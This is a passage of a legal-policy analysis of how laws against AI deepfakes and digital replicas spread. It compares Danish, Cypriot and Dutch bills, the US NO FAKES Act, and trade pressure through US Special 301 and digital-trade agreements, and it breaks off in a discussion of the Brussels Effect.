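Cyprus left pastiche out of its list of exceptions, though according to Kluwer Copyright Blog, EU law will require the courts to apply it anyway. Under the second *Pelham* ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU, pastiche can protect stylistic imitation, tribute and humour as long as the new work differs noticeably from its source. Cyprus also replaced the Danish description with the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. The Danish wording is broader, according to Mondaq's *Proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics*, because it covers anything generated by technical means. A fake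 that an editor builds by hand in ordinary video software could therefore fall under the Danish rule but not the Cypriot one.

The two countries differ on criminal penalties. The Danish drafters deliberately kept the new right out of the Copyright Act's penalty clauses. One of those clauses refers to "sections 72-75", which would have included the new section 73a, so the draft lists sections 72, 73, 74 and 75 instead. A victim in Denmark must sue for an order or compensation, as the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes, or rely on other offences such as identity theft. Cyprus attached the criminal sanctions of its copyright law, so a person who publishes an unauthorised clone could be prosecuted there under a rule that carries no criminal penalty in the Danish original.

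The Dutch bill is much more detailed, and Dral says she took most of its parts from Dutch copyright law, including the rule that a licence covers only the powers it names, the protection against seizure by creditors, and the 70-year term. The NO FAKES Act has the same maximum term, but Dral took hers from the EU's term for authors' copyright. The right she proposes also reaches further into private life. Making a deepfake of someone for one's own use would infringe it, whereas the Danish and Cypriot rules apply only once a deepfake is published.

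The difference in term matters most to the heirs of famous people. Hugenholtz points out that Charlie Chaplin and Elvis Presley both died in 1977, and that the Dutch bill could bring their estates revenue for many years. Their protection would last until the end of 2027 under the Danish term and the end of 2047 under the Dutch one. However, unless a will names somebody else, the Dutch bill leaves the right to parents, spouse and children, and the right lapses in practice when the last of them dies. Chaplin still has living children, but Presley's only child died in 2023, so nobody could exercise the right for him unless his will counts as naming a successor.

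### Why borrowing is easy and may still go wrong

The Cypriot episode would not surprise legal historians. Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing from other systems is the main source of legal change, and that most rules in most places came from somewhere else. His central example was Roman law, which European lawyers adopted many centuries after the society that produced it had disappeared. Watson concluded that lawmakers and jurists can adopt a rule without knowing much about the conditions that gave rise to it, because they borrow for convenience and for the authority of the source, and rarely ask whether the two societies are alike.

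If Watson is right, countries should copy replica laws more easily than most other laws. Cyprus and Denmark face the same software and platforms, and both apply the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how platforms handle reports of illegal content. A Cypriot drafter who copies a Danish clause doesn't need to create a new regulator or procedure for it.

Pierre Legrand argued in "The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'" (1997) that a country can copy the words of a foreign rule but not the rule itself. In his view, a rule also includes the meaning that local lawyers and judges give its words, which comes from their history and habits of thought. The copied words therefore take on a new meaning and become a different rule.

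The word "consent" appears in both the Danish and Cypriot texts but may work differently in each country. Danish law already had unwritten principles that protect a person's image. The Danish authorities say in their notes that they do not intend to give citizens a new copyright, even though the rules would sit in the Copyright Act, and Karttunen reads the bill as an attempt to supplement and perhaps codify those older principles. A Danish judge therefore has reason to treat consent under section 73a as a personal permission. Cyprus had no general personality right, image right or right of publicity, and no civil wrong of invading privacy, although its Supreme Court had allowed damages for breaches of constitutional rights in 2001. The closest rules a Cypriot judge knows are those of copyright, which an owner can assign in full. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the new right may well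 be transferable for that reason. If so, Cyprus borrowed a rule meant to protect the person and ended up with something close to an American right of publicity.

Still, Legrand's argument goes too far if it means that copying achieves nothing. An advertisement in which an AI clone of a film star recommends a cryptocurrency would be unlawful under both the Danish draft and the Cypriot law, however a judge interprets consent. The two rules give different results in harder cases, especially those about contracts.

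In "Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect" (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared how well legal institutions worked in 49 countries, using ratings of matters such as the courts' efficiency, corruption and the risk that the state would seize property. Whether a country had English, French, German or Scandinavian law mattered less than how it had received that law. Institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, adapted foreign law to local conditions, or adopted foreign law whose basic principles their people already knew. Countries that received foreign law without adapting it or knowing its principles had weaker institutions and, as a result, lower incomes.

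Their data cover whole legal systems, many of which arrived with a conqueror or a colonial government, so the result is only a rough guide to a single copyright amendment. It does point to what can go wrong in Cyprus. The parliament held no consultation, so it had little chance to adapt the rule, and the gap on licensing looks like a consequence. But Cypriot courts know copyright remedies well, and the new right uses them, so the gap may be easier to fill than the lack of debate suggests.

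Cyprus is a case of what Simmons and colleagues call emulation, because Denmark's law had no results to learn from. Cyprus could see that the Danish text came from a respected northern legal system, had received a great deal of publicity and was ready to use.

### Whether a face belongs in copyright law

The European Commission has tried to steer Denmark away from using copyright law against deepfakes. In comments dated 3 February 2026, it wrote that protecting voice, movements and appearance seems to contradict the reasoning behind copyright and intellectual property generally, which is to reward creativity and innovation. It invited Denmark to use "other instruments, other than copyright legislation", according to COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026). COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, had made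 a similar argument in the Danish consultation and prefers a general personality right.

The rest of the letter is more technical but may matter more. The Commission found that the draft never defines an imitation of a performance. It also objected that the draft protects performers for 50 years after death, which exceeds EU law, where the 50 years run from the performance. The draft would also bring imitations under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing sites answerable for what users upload, so those sites would in effect have to filter for realistic imitations of performances. Such comments do not stop a bill, since a government only has to take them into account as far as possible. B.T. reports that the October bill keeps a general right for everybody and a separate one for performers. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and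 voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that it also keeps the satire exception and the limit on dangerous misinformation.

Hugenholtz's objection is more fundamental than the Commission's. He argues that copyright and neighbouring rights exist to encourage trade in creative work, so a neighbouring right in one's face would promote deepfakes. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can withdraw consent at any time, which he thinks is the right rule for something as personal as an identity. He fears that technology companies will buy up ordinary people's deepfake rights and sell imitations of the dead to their relatives. He thinks the right would benefit celebrities, their estates and the entertainment industry, while most citizens already have the remedies they need. He cites the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who wrote that the NO FAKES Act may mainly serve the film and record producers who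 obtain licences.

Dral's memorandum contains the fullest answer, much of which follows an argument that Visser and two co-authors began in 2022. She finds a gap in each existing remedy. The Dutch portrait right doesn't cover voices, and the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. A claim in tort requires proof of damage under a vague standard. A performer's right helps only if the performance is of a literary, scientific or artistic work, and Dutch courts have applied that requirement strictly. In a case about recorded traffic bulletins, they held that phrases such as "there are currently" had no copyright protection, so the person who had spoken them got nothing. A voice clone can also be made to say sentences that have no copyright protection.

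Dral also denies that she is creating the market, since ABBA and Kiss already perform through digital doubles. She seems to be right, because voices are already traded without such a law. Michael Caine's deal with ElevenLabs needed no British image right. A right can, however, give the person imitated better terms. Under the Dutch bill a licence would have to be in writing, and Dutch rules on authors' contracts would entitle the person to fair pay, an extra share if the deepfake becomes a hit, information about its use, and a way out if the licensee never uses it. Because a Dutch statute could not override the GDPR, the person could also still withdraw consent where a producer relies on it under data protection law.

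Hugenholtz's fear of a trade in identities applies much more to Cyprus, because its law has none of these limits. Kluwer Copyright Blog warns that an actor at the start of a career could sign away a perpetual, worldwide right to synthetic performances. The general right in the Danish draft carries less risk, since Hugenholtz himself describes it as requiring strict consent. By copying the short Danish text without the law around it, Cyprus has therefore created the danger that critics of the Danish text feared.

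People also disagree about what new rights can achieve. *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* (Hugenholtz, 2025) cites a 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry, which found that existing law was sufficient and that the real problem was enforcement against anonymous people in unknown places. In October 2025, Danish member of parliament Katrine Daugaard put Hugenholtz's criticism to the culture minister and asked why the ministry had chosen a law designed to promote licensing and payment (Folketinget, *Spørgsmål 26*, 2025).

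The Danish notes to the draft give a practical reason for the rules, which the ministry says are mainly meant to trigger platforms' duty under the Digital Services Act to act against illegal content. Someone who reports a video under that act must explain why it is unlawful, and citing one clear section is easier than combining privacy principles, marketing law and the Criminal Code. This works even if the uploader is anonymous, because the platform removes the video. The reason is a better answer to the Dutch study than to Hugenholtz, since a personality right written into a statute would serve the same purpose. There is a strong case for a statute, but the reason for putting it in the Copyright Act is mostly convenience.

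Cyprus copied the Danish model's weakness on satire. Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law and could leave satire and political criticism with uncertain protection, according to Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe has conceded that the line will be hard to draw and expects the courts to draw it. The Cypriot version has the same problem, because a satirical deepfake of a minister is false by design. Kluwer Copyright Blog asks whether that makes it disinformation or whether its falsity is the joke. Dral avoids the question by allowing satire only if the publisher labels it.

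### The pull towards a common European rule

Copying between states could also lead to a common EU rule, if enough governments adopt similar laws and then ask the EU to replace them. Denmark worked towards this in 2025. Under its EU presidency, ministers from every member state except Hungary, and from five other European countries, signed a declaration on culture and media that included the principle that citizens need protection from digital replicas made without their consent. The declaration shows wide agreement on the aim but not on the means. Karttunen notes that several governments told the Danish presidency in the same period that the problem goes beyond copyright.

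The European Parliament asked for protection against imitation in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, adopted on 10 March 2026. The Commission promised to examine the matter but did not commit to any action. That answer and the February letter suggest that an EU right, if one comes, will probably not be a neighbouring right like Denmark's. Cyprus would then have to rewrite a law it had copied from a draft.

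The larger member states have not followed Denmark either. France and Italy chose criminal offences, and IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from an EU advice service for small firms, concludes that member states do not share a single legal model. Germany's courts already protect voices, so its legislature has little reason to copy Denmark's clause. Copying appeals most to countries with a gap in their law, such as Cyprus or the United Kingdom, so it is more likely to fill gaps than to replace the systems that France and Germany already have. Even so, several more small states could follow Cyprus, and Dral hopes that national laws will lead to European ones.

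The Kluwer Copyright Blog warns of the opposite outcome, in which each new national right makes EU copyright law less uniform and claimants shop for the most favourable court. Both outcomes could happen in turn, because similar but incompatible national rights burden companies that operate in every member state, which is a familiar reason for the EU to legislate.

### What would show that copying produces the same results

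A full test of whether copied laws lead to the same rulings would give the same facts to courts in Copenhagen, Nicosia and The Hague. Some of the rulings can be predicted from the three texts, assuming that Denmark passes its bill in roughly the notified form and the Netherlands passes Dral's bill.

Denmark, the Netherlands and Cyprus would all forbid the fake advertisement with the film star. Only the Dutch rule would cover a pupil who clones a teacher's voice and never shares the file, because only it applies to making a deepfake. The three would probably also disagree about a singer who sells a record company every future use of her cloned voice. Cyprus might uphold the sale. In the Netherlands she could transfer only the rights in a deepfake that she had agreed to for a particular recording, and only as far as the company needed them to exploit it. In Denmark the answer could depend on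 whether the company relied on the performers' right, which she can assign, or on the general right, which rests on her consent.

The legal treatment of labelled fakes is the hardest to predict. The Danish right protects only against imitations that could cause confusion, and the Commission pointed out that a label required by the AI Act might remove the confusion and therefore the protection. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*, the Commission wants such labels to make no difference to the assessment. The AI Act's definition, which Cyprus and Dral both use, requires content that would falsely appear authentic, so a defendant in any of the three countries could argue that a label takes the content outside the law. If the courts accept this argument, a right that is supposed to depend on consent will become a duty to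 label, much like the French offence. If they reject it, the result will be closer to the NO FAKES Act, under which a disclaimer is no defence.

This question may also be settled largely without copying. Cyprus and the Netherlands would both be using a term from an EU regulation, and only the Court of Justice can give that term a binding meaning for all member states. A ruling on it could make Cypriot and Dutch judgments more alike even if neither country's judges read the other's. The ruling might not affect Denmark, which has its own wording. Evidence of copying would be a Cypriot judge relying on a Danish decision or on the Danish ministry's notes, or Cyprus amending its law to match whatever Denmark finally passes.

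If the new rights work as the Danish ministry intends, platforms should remove reported imitations faster and more often in Denmark and Cyprus than in a member state without such a right, such as Sweden. If removals are as fast and frequent in Sweden, the cause would be the Digital Services Act or the platforms' own policies. The Danish rules would for now bind platforms only in Denmark, where they could comply by geo-blocking, so a difference between neighbouring countries should be visible. Cyprus can provide the first figures, but it has fewer people than many European cities, and a handful of complaints will be weak evidence.

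## The case that trade pressure and treaties will decide

Cyprus copied the Danish text because its government wanted a law against deepfakes. Countries have also adopted intellectual property rules they did not want, because a larger trading partner made access to its market depend on them. If Washington or Brussels did the same with replica rules, a few negotiators could decide what dozens of parliaments enact. This has worked for copyright and patents, usually some years after the larger country passed the rule itself. So far, though, American trade officials have not listed replica law among their priorities. They put more effort into stopping foreign rules on digital platforms, and many replica rules are partly platform rules.

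### How trade spread intellectual property law

In the 1980s American film, drug and software companies persuaded their government to treat weak intellectual property law abroad as an unfair trade practice. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States impose tariffs on a country after an investigation. The United States opened a Section 301 case against South Korea in 1985, and South Korea agreed within a year to rewrite its copyright and patent laws. Because Brazil refused to grant patents on medicines, the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods in 1988. It lifted them in 1990 after Brazil's president promised a patent law. Both cases meet the test that Simmons and colleagues set for coercion.

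The TRIPS Agreement of 1994 turned such demands into a general rule. It is part of the package of treaties that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and every member must accept it. Many poorer countries disliked it but accepted it because they wanted better access to foreign markets for their textiles and farm goods. It sets minimum standards, such as copyright for the author's life plus 50 years and patents for 20 years, and requires more than 160 members to enforce them. A member that breaks the rules can lose a case before a WTO panel and then face lawful trade sanctions.

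TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, but at US insistence it omits the article on moral rights, which lets authors object to distortions of their work. TRIPS therefore spread rights that companies can buy and sell, but not the one most concerned with an author's dignity. If rules on AI replicas spread in the same way, licensing rules would probably be adopted more widely than the German idea that a voice is part of its owner's personality.

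Congress created the other main tool, the Special 301 review, in 1988. Each year the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists countries whose intellectual property protection it finds inadequate. The categories, from least to most serious, are Watch List, Priority Watch List and Priority Foreign Country. USTR has 30 days after naming a Priority Foreign Country to decide whether to open a Section 301 investigation. USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), published in April, lists 26 trading partners. It names Vietnam as the first Priority Foreign Country in thirteen years, on five grounds that all concern weak enforcement against piracy, counterfeits and signal theft.

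The pressure can still produce quick results. In February 2026 Argentina signed a trade agreement with intellectual property commitments. In March it repealed guidelines that had blocked many drug patents, and in April it moved down to the Watch List. But Argentina's government favours such reforms anyway, so the pressure may have sped up the decision more than it caused it.

Copyright terms show most clearly how much market size matters. In 1993 the EU set its term at the author's life plus 70 years and denied the extra years to works from countries with shorter terms. Congress matched the term in 1998, partly so that American owners could collect royalties in Europe for longer, and American negotiators then wrote it into agreements with Singapore, Chile, Australia, South Korea and others. Canada accepted it in its agreement with the United States and Mexico, and moved from life plus 50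 years to life plus 70 at the end of 2022.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, contained the same clause. When the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven suspended it. Japan extended its copyright term to 70 years anyway, and its agreement with the EU also required the longer term. Malaysia had no such agreement and kept its 50-year term. American copyright owners still want it to adopt the longer term, according to *Additional Concerns in Other Key Foreign Markets* (2026) by IIPA, a coalition of American film, music, publishing and games associations. IIPA says more than 80 countries now have the 70-year term for at least some works.

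Trade pressure changes statutes more effectively than it changes what officials do. Under the same agreement that bound Canada, Mexico made it a crime to break copy protection, and its Supreme Court upheld the law in 2024, but USTR sees no sign that Mexican authorities apply it.

### Reciprocity and two precedents

A country that creates a new right can also spread it without threats, by protecting foreigners only if their own country protects the first country's nationals in return. This condition is called reciprocity. The usual rule in intellectual property treaties is national treatment, which means a state gives foreigners the same protection as its own nationals. Reciprocity gives foreign companies a reason to lobby their own governments for a similar right, since they have no protection in the first country until those governments act.

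The United States used its own law to press other countries to protect computer chip layouts. In the early 1980s, rivals could photograph a chip's layers and copy its layout for a fraction of the design cost, and copyright and patent law offered little protection. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a ten-year right in the layout. Foreign owners generally qualified only if their country protected American designs on similar terms, though the Commerce Department could grant interim protection to owners from countries that were moving toward such terms. Japan passed its own law in 1985. The European Community adopted a directive in December 1986 and gave its members until November 1987 to comply, about when the American interim arrangements were first due to expire. TRIPS later required all WTO members to protect layouts for at least ten years.

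Europe tried and failed to get the United States to copy its database right. A 1996 directive gave anyone who invests substantially in a database a 15-year right to stop others extracting its contents, but the right covered non-European makers only if their countries offered comparable protection. American database companies responded by lobbying for a matching law, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in 1998, but it never became law. Scientists, libraries and internet companies opposed it, and the Supreme Court had held in 1991 that the Constitution does not allow copyright in facts, which cast doubt on whether Congress could protect them another way. American publishers could also qualify for the European right without an American law by setting up a European subsidiary. In 2005 a European Commission evaluation found no proven effect on the production of databases, which weakened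 the case for copying the right.

The chip law spread because foreign manufacturers depended on American sales and few people in their own countries objected to it. The database right met organised opposition and a constitutional obstacle in the United States, the country that mattered most, and the companies it excluded could get around it. A reciprocal replica right would face similar conditions there. Film studios and record companies would lobby for it, as database companies did for the database right, but opponents would object on free-speech grounds, as Ted Cruz did to the NO FAKES Act, instead of objecting to the protection of facts.

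### Whom the replica laws protect

The NO FAKES Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would not put this kind of pressure on other countries. It defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead", and the version introduced in May has no test of nationality or reciprocity. The committee kept the definition. Asha Bhosle could therefore sue Mayk in Los Angeles under the act, although India has no equivalent statute. Michael Caine would gain a general right over his likeness in California that he lacks in London. Because foreigners would get the right whatever their own countries' laws, British and Indian performers would have no reason connected with the American market to press their governments for a similar one.

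Under the Danish draft, an American actor would normally have to rely on the general right, because the performers' right covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area. Denmark's Copyright Act already lets the government extend protection to other countries on condition of reciprocity, so the government could offer Americans the performers' right in exchange for something. Americans would gain little from the offer, because the general right already covers most of what an American actor would complain about.

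International law leaves countries free to require reciprocity, protecting foreigners only if their home countries offer similar protection. TRIPS requires national treatment only for the kinds of intellectual property it lists and, for performers, only for the rights it grants them. Neither includes a right against imitation. But reciprocity is hard to defend if a country bases the right on dignity. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, and a German court could hardly refuse an American a remedy for a pornographic deepfake because Texas law is weaker. Reciprocity therefore suits a property right in a performance much better than a personality right, and the Danish draft divides its rules this way.

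A current dispute over music royalties shows what reciprocity could mean for performers. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU held in the *RAAP* case that member states must pay American performers the same broadcasting royalties as Europeans, even though American radio stations pay performers nothing. According to the US Trade Representative, six countries have not complied: Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Slovakia and Slovenia. The European Commission has since said that it may consider legislation to overturn the ruling and impose reciprocity. In July, SoundExchange (2026), which collects digital royalties, and twelve other American groups, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asked the Trade Representative to act against the idea, including with "targeted enforcement measures" if necessary. They estimate that nearly $300 million a year is at risk.

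The groups benefit from reporting a large figure. Congress could end the dispute by making radio stations pay performers, as the American Music Fairness Act would. Performers have wanted such a law for decades, but broadcasters have kept blocking it. A European threat to withhold a replica right from Americans would involve much less money and would probably put even less pressure on Congress. The performers' unions are also asking Washington to oppose reciprocity in principle, so it would be awkward for them to request it for replicas.

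### Would an American likeness right enter trade talks?

If Congress created a right against AI replicas, American copyright industries would have good reason to seek it abroad. Under the NO FAKES Act as introduced, a record company with an exclusive contract could sue over a clone of its singer's voice, so the right would belong in part to companies that already take part in USTR's Special 301 review. The bill also calls the right "a property right" and treats it as intellectual property law for the purposes of section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. That label helps the case for covering replicas in the review, but it does not bind USTR, because the Special 301 statute defines intellectual property by its own list, which includes patents, trade marks, copyrights and chip designs. Congress added chip designs to the list in 1988, four years after creating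 the right to them, but the bill as introduced would not add replicas.

The notice-and-takedown system for copyright suggests how quickly a likeness right could spread through trade agreements. Congress created the system in 1998, and by 2003 trade agreements with Singapore and Chile contained versions of it. If Congress passed a likeness right in 2027, similar clauses could appear in trade agreements in the early 2030s. If the bill lapses in January, the United States would be asking other countries for a right it does not have itself. Its negotiators have sometimes obtained more from partners than Congress had enacted, but they seldom begin by asking for it.

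OpenAI and YouTube back the NO FAKES Act partly because it protects the makers of general tools and the platforms that respond to complaints. American negotiators who wanted its replica right in a trade agreement would want those protections in it too. They would then be asking the EU to reconsider stricter rules, such as the ban on selling image generators without safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Trade pressure for a replica right could therefore strengthen the law in countries that have no such right and weaken it in countries that have strict rules on tools.

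For now, trade demands do not address AI imitation of people. The passage on AI in the 2026 Special 301 report deals only with copyright. In it, the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) supports legal frameworks in which AI developers respect copyright and license what they use, and says it will "monitor" the subject. In *USTR Special 301 Report Upholds Intellectual Property as US Trade Priority* (2026), the record companies' association RIAA welcomed the passage as support for copyright.

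In its submission (IIPA 2026), the industry asks the government to oppose copyright exceptions for training AI on protected works, and recommends eight countries for the Priority Watch List and eleven for the Watch List. The covering letter contains no request about replicas, and Denmark is on neither list. If the film and music companies had thought that the Danish model helped or hurt them much, they would probably have said so in the submission.

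In October 2023 the recording industry asked USTR to add Voicify, a site that produced songs in imitated voices, to its annual list of notorious piracy markets, according to The Verge's *RIAA wants AI voice cloning sites on government piracy watchlist* (2023). The industry presented cloning as a copyright threat, the only argument available because USTR had no likeness right to enforce. A federal likeness right would let it complain about the imitation itself. The list would be the natural place to start, because it names individual sites and does not require a dispute with a government.

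### What treaties offer performers

Existing treaties protect recorded performances better than they protect the performers. The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996, which has 114 parties by USTR's count, covers sound. WIPO's 2012 Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, in force since April 2020, extends similar protection to actors and others who appear in films and videos. It lets them control the recording of their performances and the copying, distribution and online release of those recordings for at least 50 years. They can also object to distortions that harm their reputation, though under a statement attached to the treaty, ordinary editing and dubbing do not count.

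These rights depend on a performance that took place. If a producer alters an actor's recorded scene so that the character gives a racist speech, the actor could invoke the right against distortion. But if a company generates an entirely new scene from a scan of the actor's face, the scene contains no earlier performance to distort or copy. The actor might still argue that the company copied recordings to train its software, but the treaty does not settle whether that requires permission, and the argument would not apply to the new scene. Neither treaty protects a schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice, because both cover only performers of artistic works and folklore.

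The United States signed the Beijing Treaty in 2012 and the EU in 2013, but neither had ratified it by 2025. American performers therefore cannot rely on Washington to enforce it as a trade obligation. Its history also suggests how talks on a replica treaty would go. Negotiators had agreed on nineteen of twenty articles by 2000, but the conference collapsed over whether an actor's rights should pass automatically to the producer, as American studios wanted. Agreement took another twelve years, and the final text leaves the question to each country. Tennessee and France disagree in the same way over whether an actor can sell a replica outright, so a replica treaty would probably leave that to national law too. Countries would then agree on requiring consent, but contracts would still differ.

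A dispute in Costa Rica shows what American companies want from such treaties. Its legislature is considering a bill that would implement the Beijing Treaty and give performers an additional right to payment, which a collecting society would have to manage. IIPA objects that this right departs from international norms and may breach Costa Rica's trade agreement with the United States. It also opposes similar rights in Belgium and Germany that performers cannot sign away. The Dutch replica bill would be open to the same complaint because it guarantees fair pay and an extra share of the proceeds when a work is a hit. American companies might well support a Dutch right in one's face and still ask USTR to oppose the clauses that most help the person depicted.

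WIPO is the obvious forum for a new treaty, but its copyright committee is busy with older disputes. IIPA complains about the committee's work on a broadcasting treaty, exceptions to copyright, and payment for digital uses. It wants the last removed from the agenda, although performers from many countries might raise replicas in that discussion. WIPO normally proceeds by consensus, so a few determined members can hold up a text. When the EU helped push through a treaty on regional product names without consensus in 2015, the United States stayed out, and USTR still lists it as a grievance. Eggers argues on Verfassungsblog that a purely national solution to deepfakes will not suffice. She is right that the cases cross borders, but a WIPO treaty is unlikely to provide an international solution this decade.

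### American pressure against digital rules

American copyright industries want stronger laws abroad, but the US government is using tariffs to get weaker digital ones. *The New Containment Doctrine*, a March 2026 analysis by Moon Nguyen and Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a campaign to stop countries from copying the EU's rules on large platforms. The trade agreements use almost identical wording. One clause forbids digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Another commits the partner to avoid "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products delivered online.

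| Partner | What the text requires | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Both clauses, but "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest" | Signed; not in force in March 2026 |
| Indonesia, Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala | Both clauses, with no such exception | Signed; not in force in March 2026 |
| Ecuador | Similar wording in its framework | Non-binding framework in March; USTR called the agreement complete in April |
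| Thailand | Similar wording in its framework | Non-binding framework; talks continuing in April |
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | Only a promise on "harmful digital services taxes" | Framework; talks continuing in April |
| European Union | A promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Framework of August 2025, which the Commission says does not cover its platform laws |

The six signed agreements were awaiting domestic approval in March, and it is unconfirmed whether any has taken effect since. Bangladesh and Taiwan had also completed agreements by April, according to USTR. The clauses are therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to promise than of what binds them in December 2026. The promises may also have weakened, because governments signed to escape tariffs and the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers. Washington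 can still impose tariffs under Section 301, but it must investigate first.

Malaysia's exception could help it defend a rule that makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes. Such a rule is clearly regulation in the public interest, and Malaysia could argue this without having to show that the rule treats American companies equally. But the wording leaves unclear whether the exception overrides the duty not to discriminate, and Nguyen and Luck doubt that it gives Malaysia much room to regulate. Indonesia has no such exception, so it would have to argue that its rule does not discriminate at all.

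Washington has gone further against the EU. In 2025 USTR named the Digital Services Act as a trade barrier, and around the turn of the year the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, threatened retaliatory tariffs after the EU fined X under the act, according to a letter to him from Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat and a critic of the administration's trade policy. This matters for replicas because Denmark plans to enforce its new right mainly through the act. The Commission has not reopened the act, and the EU's market is large enough for it to resist the pressure.

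The United Kingdom is the closest test because the dispute there concerned AI-made images. Warren writes that the administration paused negotiations after reports that Britain would apply its Online Safety Act to image generators. She dates this to spring 2025, but the *Telegraph* article she cites appeared on 16 December 2025. Other newspapers were also reporting then that the United States had suspended a technology agreement signed that September. They gave other reasons as well, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

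Britain did not soften its rules on sexual deepfakes. Its regulator opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after users made such images with the Grok chatbot. A new offence of creating them and a promise of a 48-hour removal deadline followed in February. Malaysia and Indonesia also acted against Grok. Trade pressure has not so far stopped governments from dealing with the kind of replica that voters care about most.

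Evidence from larger economies on other digital rules is similar. Brazil has kept a competition bill that would mostly affect American platforms, despite a Section 301 investigation. South Korea drafted a milder law on how platforms treat merchants, partly to avoid such a dispute, but Washington still complained. Nguyen and Luck conclude that the campaign works on small economies that want tariff relief and have little digital trade to regulate. Under pressure, such countries might adopt weaker replica rules or none, but few other legislatures would follow their lead.

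### Discriminatory rule or favoured property right?

USTR receives conflicting advice on foreign intellectual property rules. In the 2026 review, CCIA, an association of technology and communications companies, asked it to identify and discourage discriminatory practices "under the guise of IP". CCIA's main examples are laws that make search engines and social networks pay news publishers, often through a right close to copyright. CCIA also objects to South Korea's "discriminatory computational thresholds", probably a reference to the AI Basic Act, the law that contains the country's labelling duty. IIPA wants stronger exclusive rights and faster removal of infringing material. USTR has adopted something from each side. Its Special 301 report passes on the complaint that the Digital Services Act may be too lenient on platforms to protect right holders, while its 2025 report on trade barriers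 treats the same act as a burden on American companies.

Washington could defend or oppose a Danish replica right. The right resembles the property that Washington defends, because Denmark has placed it in the Copyright Act, requires consent, and lets performers license it. But its main purpose is to trigger the removal duties that Washington attacks. If Denmark took the Commission's advice and moved the rule out of copyright law, the rule would look less like intellectual property and more like platform regulation.

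How a rule is drafted affects the risk more than which act it sits in. A right that binds everyone who publishes an imitation, whether a teenager or Meta, does not discriminate in law, but it could discriminate in effect if nearly all the complaints went to American services. The agreements leave unclear whether they cover that case. The words "in law or in fact" appear only in the clause on taxes, so Malaysian lawyers could argue that the clause on digital services covers only open discrimination. American negotiators could answer that trade law has long recognised hidden discrimination. Nguyen and Luck point out that the agreements do not say how such a dispute would be decided. In practice the United States would judge for itself and then choose whether to impose a tariff.

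Rules on intimate images are the safest from trade pressure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms in the United States 48 hours to remove such images, so Washington would struggle to call a British copy of it discriminatory. India's two-hour deadline, which also covers non-sexual impersonation, is more exposed because India is negotiating a trade agreement and is on the Priority Watch List. A general right to one's likeness is in the middle. If Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, American officials would find it hard to attack foreign versions with similar limits. The most vulnerable rules are duties on companies that make AI tools, especially duties that apply only above a size threshold or carry fines set as a share of worldwide turnover. The EU's ban on unsafe image generators carries such a fine and has no counterpart in the NO FAKES Act.

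Two annual USTR reports will give the earliest sign of which way Washington has decided. If the Special 301 report, issued each April, lists a country's failure to protect American singers from cloning, the United States is pressing other countries to adopt replica laws. Washington will be trying to keep such laws from spreading if the Danish or Indian rules appear in the report on foreign trade barriers, issued each spring.

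## The case that companies will apply one rule worldwide

Copying and trade pressure both need a second government to change its law, but a company can apply a rule abroad without any change in the law there. When YouTube gives singers a way to remove clones of their voices, a singer in Kuala Lumpur may get the same power as one in Nashville, though Malaysia's parliament has never voted on it. It is less clear which country's rule companies will apply, and why they would apply it outside that country.

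### Bradford's five conditions

The best-known theory of this route comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argues that the EU sets standards for much of the world by regulating only its own market. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version, explains the steps. A foreign company that wants European customers has to meet European rules. It often finds that making one product costs less than making two, so it sells the European version everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels Effect. The company may then lobby its own government for the same rule, and if the government adopts it, the effect becomes de jure.

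The idea grew out of the "California effect", in which manufacturers built everything to California's strict standards because they needed the state's customers. Bradford's European examples include McDonald's removing soft plastic toys from its Happy Meals in the United States. McDonald's did this without being threatened, which is why Bradford distinguishes the effect from coercion and expects the stricter regulator to win even when two great powers disagree.

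The effect depends on five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. Its rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Running different versions for different markets must also be illegal, technically hard or uneconomic for the company, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

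The EU and the United States are both large markets. The EU has about 450 million people, and the United States has about 340 million, who are richer on average. No large AI company has permanently left either market, though several have launched products late in Europe.

The United States has an advantage in enforcement because most of the companies are based there. An American court could enforce its orders against the Los Angeles firm that did not appear before the Bombay High Court. The EU can impose heavier fines but has more trouble enforcing them against firms with no European office. AI World, which surveys the academic debate, cites Czerniawski (2024), who shows that European authorities have struggled to enforce data protection law outside the EU and expects the same of the AI Act.

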